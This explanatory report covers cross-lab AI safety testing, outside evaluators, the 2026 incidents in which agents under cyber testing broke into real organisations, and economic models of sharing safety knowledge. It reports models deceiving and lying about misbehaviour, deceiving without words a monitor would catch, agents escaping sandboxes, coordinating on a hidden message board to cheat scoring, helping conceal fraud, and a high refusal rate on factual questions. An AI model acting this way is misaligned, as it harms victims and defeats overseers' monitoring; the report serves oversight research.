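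When tested on factual questions without web search, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. As a result, they made few false statements but were less useful. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. In a test of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong is as accurate when it answers as one that answers all 100 and gets 50 wrong, and a user might reasonably prefer either.

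OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks that tempted a model to deceive, such as an impossible programming job. It ran each task 100 times and recorded whether the model misbehaved and whether it lied about it afterwards. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. Overall, the two companies' models differed very little.

OpenAI's researchers read the models' reasoning and found that when o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly, whereas Opus 4 often deceived people while avoiding any words that suggested deception. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for such words would therefore catch o3 more easily.

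### Why the results are hard to compare

heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* notes that the two reports aren't directly comparable, because each company used its own tests. The comparisons within each report have problems too. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and the software passed instructions about tools to the model as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues think this muddied the results of the most complicated scenarios but made little difference to those on misuse and sycophancy.

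This software made OpenAI's models look worse than they were. The choice of scenarios probably had the opposite effect. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, and OpenAI developed most of its deception tasks by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. A scenario adjusted until Claude fails is good at exposing Claude's faults, but it may miss a different weakness in GPT-4.1 that nobody at Anthropic has thought to look for. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out.

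AI graders are another source of error. OpenAI's grader misgraded responses from every model, but more often from the Claude models, which tended to redirect a conversation to something harmless instead of refusing outright. The grader sometimes wrongly scored this as compliance. A company that tests only its own models may never notice such a fault, because it has built its grader around the way those models refuse.

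Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a grader's own values can also bias its judgments. They gave AI graders conversations in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had followed the instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant". The graders' instructions said that developers would use non-compliant examples to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the instructions said that developers would discourage the behaviour in compliant examples instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%, although the conversations and the correct label were the same. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time under the original instructions.

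The researchers had chosen conversations about values that Claude tends to defend, so judges from other companies might fail on different subjects. Still, when a lab uses its own model to grade a rival's, the grader's opinions may affect the score. Anthropic's judge in 2025 usually had no information about whose model it was grading, which guards against simple favouritism but not against this problem. Using graders from several companies would help, as would having people check a random sample of the labels.

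### What each lab learned

OpenAI learned little about its models that it didn't already know, judging by its report. Anthropic's tests showed that OpenAI's reasoning models were generally safer than its other models, as OpenAI had already found internally. The weaknesses Anthropic identified, including misuse and sycophancy, mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. What was new to OpenAI was largely the tests themselves, which included scenarios for behaviour it hadn't made a priority, such as whistleblowing and a tendency to drift into spiritual language in very long conversations.

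Anthropic said that it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, but it didn't name a failure that had surprised it. The best candidates are the high refusal rate on factual questions, the odd result in the tutoring test and Opus 4's tendency to deceive without using the language of deception. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic already knew about these from its own unpublished tests. Anthropic did learn how badly its tools suited OpenAI's models, which it couldn't have found out by testing only Claude.

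| | Mostly confirmation | Probably new |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its reasoning models were safer; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were open to misuse; sycophancy was a problem | Test scenarios for unusual behaviour; the need for common testing software |
| Anthropic | Claude was good at following a system message; every model could be sycophantic | High refusal rates without web search; reasoning that hid deception; faults in its testing tools |

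Confirmation from a rival has some value, because a lab has reasons to test its own product leniently. If a lab's own tests miss 20% of serious failures and a rival's tests catch half of those, only 10% get through. But if both labs' tests miss the same failures, the rival's tests catch nothing extra, however carefully the rival runs them.

The reports were published too late to influence OpenAI's next big release, GPT-5, which had come out about three weeks earlier, in early August 2025. Neither company had included GPT-5 in the exercise. OpenAI said it was better on misuse, sycophancy and false statements. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had improved on misuse and, to a lesser extent, on sycophancy. Neither company showed that the exercise had led to any of these improvements. The companies have since replaced all six models several times, so the figures are of very little use for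 judging the systems people use now.

Anthropic was pleased with the exercise but expected projects like it to remain a small part of its safety testing. Bowman and colleagues explained that joint testing takes a lot of organising and that the testers often lack experience with the other company's models. The organising would get harder with more companies, since five labs that all wanted to test one another would need ten agreements and twenty sets of tests.

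### The second round

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to agreeing on a second exercise. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the proposed deal would give each company API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. It would be legally binding, and neither company would keep the other's data. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed the deal earlier in the year, and it excluded unreleased models.

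Accounts of what happened next differ. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped the deal at the contracts stage. Ehsan was writing for an investment site, and neither company appears to have confirmed this. But by early December neither had announced an agreement or published new results, so a second round almost certainly hasn't taken place. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety, but this doesn't show that the companies were testing each other's models.

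Even if the companies had signed the agreement, it would have left a large gap. The break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, and a rival with access only to commercial products could not have foreseen it. The promise not to keep data makes sense between companies that worry about distillation, but depending on its wording, it could have made a disputed result hard to check, since the tester might have had to delete the transcripts.

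### Releasing the tests

Anthropic's preferred alternative in 2025 was to release its tests for others to run. It was already preparing to share its blackmail scenarios, its tests of whether models can evade a monitor, and its auditing agent. It has since released Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations and tasks so researchers can see how a model behaves.

A lab that runs a rival's test on its own model avoids many of the problems of the 2025 exercise. It can test the model before release without showing anyone an unfinished product, read all of the model's reasoning, and connect its tools properly. Once a test is published, any developer can use it, including those that nobody would invite into a bilateral agreement.

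However, a developer that releases a test doesn't automatically see the results other developers get with it. If Google runs Petri on an unreleased Gemini model and finds something alarming, it can tell Anthropic, but using the tool doesn't oblige it to. Anthropic may not even learn that Google has used Petri. Released tests therefore spread methods much better than findings about particular models. Developers can also train their models to pass a public test, deliberately or by accident, so someone has to keep writing new scenarios.

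Shared software would make released tests easier to use. OpenAI said after the exercise that more standardisation would simplify future rounds, and suggested that government bodies such as the American CAISI and the British AISI were well placed to help.

### Testing without an agreement

A lab can also test a rival's public models without negotiating with the rival. In summer 2026 Lynch and colleagues, a group that included Anthropic researchers, published tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They used Petri to place each model in the same simulated situation 20 times, then used GPT-5.5 to sort the results.

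In one scenario the model works as an agent on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company. He has paid himself $35,000 and doesn't want his investors to find out. The researchers counted how often each model altered the company's records to help hide the payment. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs, refused in others, and in at least one warned the investors without his knowledge.

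These numbers can't be used to rank the models. By the study's statistical method, a model that behaves well in all 20 runs could still misbehave up to 16% of the time. The researchers had also refined this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they warn that a low score may only mean they hadn't found the version that would make a particular model misbehave. They would like researchers to agree on fixed scenarios that don't favour any developer.

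The study is still a good example of diffusion. The researchers published the transcripts, so xAI or DeepSeek can read exactly what its model did without signing an agreement or offering anything in return. A tester that has no confidentiality agreement can generally share what it learns, subject to the rival's terms of service and the tester's own judgement about what would help attackers. It can also decide not to publish, as Google DeepMind reportedly did with its research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

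A rival can also withdraw access. In August 2025, the same month the two companies published their reports, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service because its programmers used Claude while building new GPT models. Safety testing could accidentally trigger the same response, because thousands of automated conversations from a competitor look a lot like distillation. A tester without an agreement also normally has to work with the rival's filters on, which shows how the product behaves but can hide what the underlying model would do.

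Developers could reduce the first problem by writing an exception for safety testing into their terms of service. A rival would register its account, say what it planned to test and promise not to train on the answers. Writing the exception would take much less work than negotiating a separate agreement with each rival, and smaller companies could use it too.

### Evaluators who work with several labs

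Third-party evaluators can get access that a rival never will. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent "embedded evaluators" work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Until then outsiders had mostly tested finished or nearly finished models, and in November Kumari reported that much of the testing still took place inside the developers.

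OpenAI's agreements with its first four evaluators allow much more access than Anthropic had in 2025. According to ITPro, evaluators may get source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved copies of models from different stages of training, and conversations with the staff responsible, depending on the task. Apollo Research will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

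Transluce's assignment could be especially useful to other labs, because if OpenAI forgot to run a test, some of its competitors probably did too. But the public commitments cover reports to the public, not what an evaluator may tell another client in confidence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled. For now, other labs can count on learning only what an evaluator publishes, and the developer has considerable influence over that.

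Evaluators can still spread what they learn without breaking a confidence, because they carry their methods from one client to the next. In the 2025 exercise, for example, OpenAI tested Claude on deception tasks that Apollo had helped it design. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo also helped arrange the exercise. An evaluator that sees a monitor fail at one lab may not be able to describe the failure to the next, but it can make sure its tests there would catch the same failure. METR is well placed to do this, since it has investigated agent break-ins at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

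This works only if several labs are willing to admit the same evaluator. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. The usual worry is that a business partner will be too lenient. A business partner may also be poorly placed to share findings between labs, since OpenAI or Google would have good reason to keep a competitor's partner away from their unreleased models. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work, and these might find it easier to work for every lab.

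Huo (2026) reported questions about the independence of evaluators and the state of their science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers, but gave it only a C+.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed it had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may not hear about failed experiments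 that nobody wrote up, even if they have access to all of the company's files.

Better contracts could solve part of the problem. They could specify what staff may discuss, let evaluators reuse any test they develop, and allow them to describe a type of failure to other labs after a fixed delay, without naming the lab where they found it. The delay could be a few weeks for a failed training method and a few days for a weakness that attackers might already be using. Without a term allowing such disclosure, Apollo could find out at OpenAI that a safeguard doesn't work and have to keep quiet while Anthropic spends six months building the same safeguard.

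## How news of the 2026 agent break-ins passed between developers

In July 2026 an outside tester carried a warning from one lab to several others within days. AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of these agents were taking security tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated company so that its developer can learn how dangerous it might be, but some of the companies turned out to be real.

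The break-ins had two main causes. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that had no direct internet access and attacked Hugging Face. Most of the other cases involved Irregular, a security company that tests new models for several developers. Irregular had mistakenly left test machines connected to the internet, and models sometimes treated real businesses as part of the exercise.

### The order of events

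OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. OpenAI (2026) described separate cases in a post on 4 August, and Meta issued a statement on 5 August, reported in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed its cases on 18 September, after an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

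| Developer and setting | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who heard privately | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | April onwards | 23–24 July | Irregular and the victims, 27 July (Anthropic couldn't reach one) | 30 July |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | Late July at the latest | Victims and authorities, dates not given | 18 September |
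| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Not given | 29 July | Victims, date not given | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Not given | Late July, according to Irregular | Not given | 5 August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, a British government test | 25–28 July | 3 August for OpenAI | OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August |

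Where the dates are known, the developers mostly took longer to notice a break-in than to disclose it. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident and six days to publish. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack and one more day to announce it. Google was slower to publish, waiting about seven weeks after Irregular's warning.

### How OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search

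OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to work out what had happened. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that an AI agent had got into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 19 July led to a separate investigation, which found Hugging Face login credentials that the agents had collected. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that Hugging Face's own inquiry had found traces of OpenAI's systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August.

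Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, which it says prompted the search. It reviewed 141,006 test runs. On the first day, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The two victims it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

Only six of those runs involved a break-in, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one. Anthropic knew from OpenAI's announcement to look for any sign that a model had got online from a test that should have been sealed. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account is good evidence that one lab's disclosure led another to find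 its own failures, especially since the admission was embarrassing.

Neither company's account mentions a private warning before 21 July. OpenAI published a day after tracing the attack, so a private message about Hugging Face could have given Anthropic at most one extra day's notice, though an earlier warning about the agents' behaviour could have given it much more.

On 26 May an OpenAI team saw agents passing messages to each other and getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June staff on call linked suspicious network activity to a security test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of JFrog software on the research network. OpenAI reported a weakness in the software to JFrog the next day and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that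 OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

If OpenAI had sent its rivals a short note when it wrote to JFrog, the rivals would have had 15 days' more notice. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement might have covered such a note, though its categories fit attacks on models better than harm caused by models. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered, so they could hardly have warned Anthropic about it.

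News of the attack didn't stop the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) from starting a test with live internet access on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI wanted the agents to work under conditions like a real attacker's. On 28 July its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond their instructions, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another lab. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

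AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so it wasn't repeating Irregular's mistake. But Anthropic had suspended its own cyber tests two days before AISI's began, and its 30 July account doesn't mention telling AISI.

### What Irregular passed on

Irregular ran tests with the same fault for four competing developers, so it was better placed than any of them to notice a pattern. In one test, it gave a fictional company a name that turned out to belong to a real website, and different models attacked that site. But Irregular didn't know about the problem until it heard from Anthropic on 27 July. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April and Google's were in May, so closer checking in April might have prevented the Gemini break-ins.

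Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, explains why the company found the break-ins hard to detect. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and monitoring software works poorly on tests that consist largely of attacks. This is a reasonable excuse for missing the break-ins in the transcripts, but it doesn't explain why nobody had checked whether the machines could reach the internet, which Anthropic lists among the precautions that would have helped.

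Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic and a day before Anthropic published. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson says the company notified all the relevant labs in late July.

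Irregular's findings from one client therefore reached others, and at least OpenAI heard before the public did. This happened because the labs shared a contractor. A lab that used different testers would have had to wait for Anthropic's post. Irregular also cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to an unnamed person cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That protected every client at once, including any that hadn't yet searched its own logs.

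Irregular was much less open with the public. In early August a reporter asked whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and a spokesperson declined to go into details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In a post later that month, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google hadn't commented, and in September Irregular confirmed that Gemini's break-ins were part of the same issue. Confidentiality may have prevented Irregular from naming Google, but it didn't have to claim that every relevant customer had commented.

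Irregular's post also traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Another evaluator checking its own tests for the same fault would need to know which account is right. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. AISI had given the number of incidents, the models involved and when it detected them. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said of Irregular's post, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

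Irregular called for better ways to share information between organisations. It suggested that labs and testers agree in advance on how to exchange sensitive evidence such as transcripts. It also promised a white paper on safe testing, but The Record noted that Irregular had given no publication date.

### What the August reports gave rivals

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis. By then Anthropic had searched its logs. The short notice in July had been enough to help a rival detect a similar problem, but the longer reports were more useful for preventing future ones.

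According to OpenAI's report, some of the trouble began with tasks that the agents had no legitimate way to finish. In May, for example, an agent needed files it couldn't reach from its sealed environment, and it tried to get around the restrictions. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. A rival can look for similar mistakes in its own training tasks without knowing the technique the agent tried.

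According to the report, some of the agents that took part in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while earlier agents were using their unapproved message board. These agents found a new way to communicate after OpenAI rebuilt the software and closed the old routes. OpenAI doesn't prove that the training caused this, but another lab in the same position would have good reason to check the model as well as the software.

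Rivals could also copy parts of OpenAI's new monitoring system, which examines a model's reasoning and actions and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim is less useful to a rival than the design, because OpenAI built the system after learning what these agents had done, and the next group may behave differently.

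METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave rivals an outside view of the agents' conduct. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board. They developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Other labs often run many copies of a model at once, and testing a single agent could miss this kind of cooperation.

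The investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, much less than the permanent access that OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in September. They said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Most of the warnings that OpenAI missed came earlier, so rivals have to rely largely on OpenAI for information about them.

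METR wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations. It had recently documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. If the companies kept their records in a common format, a lab that found a new kind of failure could ask its rivals to search for it without handing over their logs.

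### What Anthropic changed

After its July review, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that earlier in August, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. Both companies had incidents of their own to respond to, so the dates don't show that one pause led to the other.

By the end of August Anthropic was ready to resume testing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes changes to containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and the temporary transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. The rules for testers are the change most likely to help other labs, if contractors that must meet Anthropic's requirements take the same precautions with all their clients.

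Anthropic's view of the cause seems to have changed. In July it said that its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were offline. It noted that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real system, while a newer research model had stopped. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its pre-release tests had failed to warn of "misalignment of this severity". It has since added tests of the behaviour, including a faulty exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems.

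This resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's report, although Anthropic may have got the idea from its own incidents. A rival that had read only the July account could reasonably have closed its internet connections and left its alignment tests unchanged. Early disclosure therefore worked well as a prompt to search but was less reliable as a guide to what to fix. Anthropic would have done rivals a disservice if it had published in July and never followed up.

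### Whether earlier disclosure would have done harm

A developer can defend a delay by arguing that publication would expose the victims or draw attackers to an unfixed weakness, and both risks existed here. Irregular writes that the real website in its test lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could break into it easily, so naming the site could have invited more attacks. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in a commercial product, and describing them fully before JFrog had fixed them would have helped anyone who wanted to attack the product's other users.

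OpenAI and Anthropic both published quickly while withholding some details. OpenAI left the software's name out of its first announcement and added it a week later. Anthropic didn't name its victims and held back most of its transcripts. Because of OpenAI's omission, a lab that used the same software may have lost a week in which it could have protected itself, unless JFrog had warned it. Anthropic was still able to search its logs, because that required only a general description of what had gone wrong.

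The same argument is weaker against a private warning in early July, which needn't have named the software.

Google made no announcement about its own cases in August or September, even though Irregular says it had resolved the problem before Anthropic's post of 30 July, and three developers had described their own cases by 5 August. Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but by then Gemini had already used guessed or exposed login details to enter real companies' systems.

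News of a break-in can come late because nobody noticed it at first, rather than because a company kept quiet. Australia's government learned on 10 September that an AI agent had got into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The dates don't show how much of those twelve weeks passed before anyone noticed.

Google's rivals probably had little need for a warning from Google, since Irregular had already told the affected labs and Anthropic had told everyone else. But Google's silence delayed a useful comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs in which it recognised that the target was real, while Gemini reportedly stopped each time. The difference may be due to chance or to the details of the tests. If it was due to training, Anthropic had a reason in July to ask Google about its methods, but Google didn't publicly describe Gemini's behaviour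 until September.

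## Whether shared safety knowledge lowers risk or lets developers go faster

Suppose Google had told Anthropic in July 2026 how it got Gemini to stop after breaking into a real company, and the method had worked on Claude. Anthropic could have made Claude safer and kept to its schedule. Or it could have decided that Claude was now safe enough to train harder and release sooner, and lost some of the added safety, much as people drive faster because they are wearing a seatbelt. If every lab made the second choice, sharing safety findings might speed up AI development and leave the danger about the same.

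### A worked example of the offset

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this objection numerically with an economic model of competing labs. A lab's stock of safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month, and its hazard, the monthly rate at which it risks causing a catastrophe, is multiplied by e^(−S). After 18 months, S is 1.55, so the hazard is about 0.21 of what it would be without any safety knowledge.

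If sharing doubles the rate to 0.172 a month, S reaches 3.10 after 18 months and the multiplier falls to about 0.045. But if their new confidence leads the labs to finish in 9 months, S reaches only 1.55 and the multiplier is back at 0.21.

The doubling is an assumption. Three labs could triple each other's rate if their research never overlapped and they shared everything immediately, but real labs repeat each other's work, and some findings arrive too late to use.

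The example also makes a complete offset look easier than it is in Gan's model. No lab in the model can finish in 9 months, because doubling the computing power for capability research speeds it up by only about 41%. Even a lab that puts 95% of its computing power into capability research needs 14.6 months, and by then the doubled rate of learning would have brought the multiplier down to about 0.08.

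### Gan's four results

The labs in the model compete during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety, chooses how much to put into capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the future profits of all of them. Labs that finish the takeoff earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead over two rivals who are tied with each other raises a lab's chance from a third to 55%.

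Three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The outcomes differ because a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it removes much more danger. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and because waiting hurts its chance of winning the prize.

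Adding labs makes each of them race harder. Each lab puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three and 95% when there are four. This result depends on what the model assumes about the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that extra competitors reduce recklessness in a model where disaster is possible only past an unknown threshold.

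A lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If it adopts the research share that the rule would set, its rivals cut their own shares only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

The remaining result is that if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all the others forward, so each has to account for all the danger it adds.

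Gan presents the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan set the rate of 0.086 so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, the effect that the AI Futures Project expected from a system of outside safety assessments. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

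### Safety findings in the same model

Gan models publication only for capability findings, so the result about publication doesn't show that sharing safety findings slows the race. Gan writes that publishing capability findings, publishing safety findings and enforcing a safety allocation "have different effects", and also treats monitoring how much computing power goes to safety as a different policy, because monitoring makes no finding public. The reasoning behind the result doesn't apply to safety findings either, because a lab that publishes a better way to monitor its agents keeps its lead in capability, so speed still helps it win.

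Gan does test what happens when safety research becomes more productive, which is close to what regular sharing would do.

| Safety knowledge gained per month | Risk if labs keep research at 50% | Research share racing labs choose | Risk after they choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 0.086 (baseline) | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.108 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 0.129 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
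| 0.172 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Doubling the baseline rate would reduce the risk from 75% to 32% if the labs kept the same pace. Because they speed up as much as they can, the risk falls only to 44%. Across the higher rates, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so most of the reduction remains.

The result at the lowest rate is more surprising. Labs also race flat out when safety research is less productive, because waiting does little to make them safer. Raising the rate from 0.065 to 0.086 therefore slows them down. They cut research from 95% to 50%, and the risk falls from 89% to 75%. If they had kept research at 95%, the risk would have fallen only to 81%. In a field with few reliable methods, sharing might make it worthwhile for labs to slow down. This result is fragile, because at half the baseline rate Gan found no equilibrium in which the labs all behave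 alike.

These cases all concern a lasting increase in the rate of learning. A single finding that cuts danger by a fixed proportion could produce a larger offset, because it makes waiting less valuable without making later research more productive. Gan doesn't model this, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a shared method cuts every lab's hazard by 8%. A month's delay then removes 8% less danger, and the labs raise their research share from 50% to about 75%. This higher share would raise the risk from 75% to 79% without the method, and to about 77% with it. A method that halved the hazard would lead the labs to raise their research share to the 95% limit, but the risk would still fall to about 57%.

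### When better safety slows developers down

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the closest thing to a model of shared safety knowledge, from a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In one scenario, researchers share a safety breakthrough with every company and government. A few years later, AI systems are as dangerous as before because companies have used the breakthrough to build more powerful systems.

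Safety improvements still lower risk if companies are already close to the highest performance they can reach, because they then have little room to take on more risk. Small improvements may therefore achieve nothing while large ones help, much as in the calculation from Gan's figures. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, so the two-percentage-point increase in that calculation deserves little weight.

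A safety finding will make a reckless company safer if it already goes as fast as it can, because it cannot respond by speeding up. A moderately careful company may use the finding to go faster, so a lab that shares only with rivals it considers responsible could be choosing the recipients most likely to offset the benefit.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that the effect of cheaper computing power on safety similarly depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. They leave open when sharing insights that raise productivity would make developers safer.

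*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. In its model, two firms face a common safety threshold that rises at a steady speed. There is no danger below the threshold, but once the leading firm passes it, both firms face a chance of disaster. Each firm can choose any speed from pausing to racing, and can respond to what the other does. When the threshold rises faster, a firm that stays level with it gives up less growth.

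Suppose, for example, that a firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of its own capability and falls by 1 for each unit of its rival's, and that above the threshold the hazard is a constant 0.3. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium, because a firm could gain by abandoning it. At 80% of top speed, both racing and restraint are equilibria. At 90%, restraint is still an equilibrium but permanent racing no longer is.

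Firms that hold back in this way still use all the extra safety to go faster, because they raise their speed exactly as much as the threshold rises. But their risk does not increase, so a lab that speeds up after receiving a safety finding hasn't necessarily undone the benefit.

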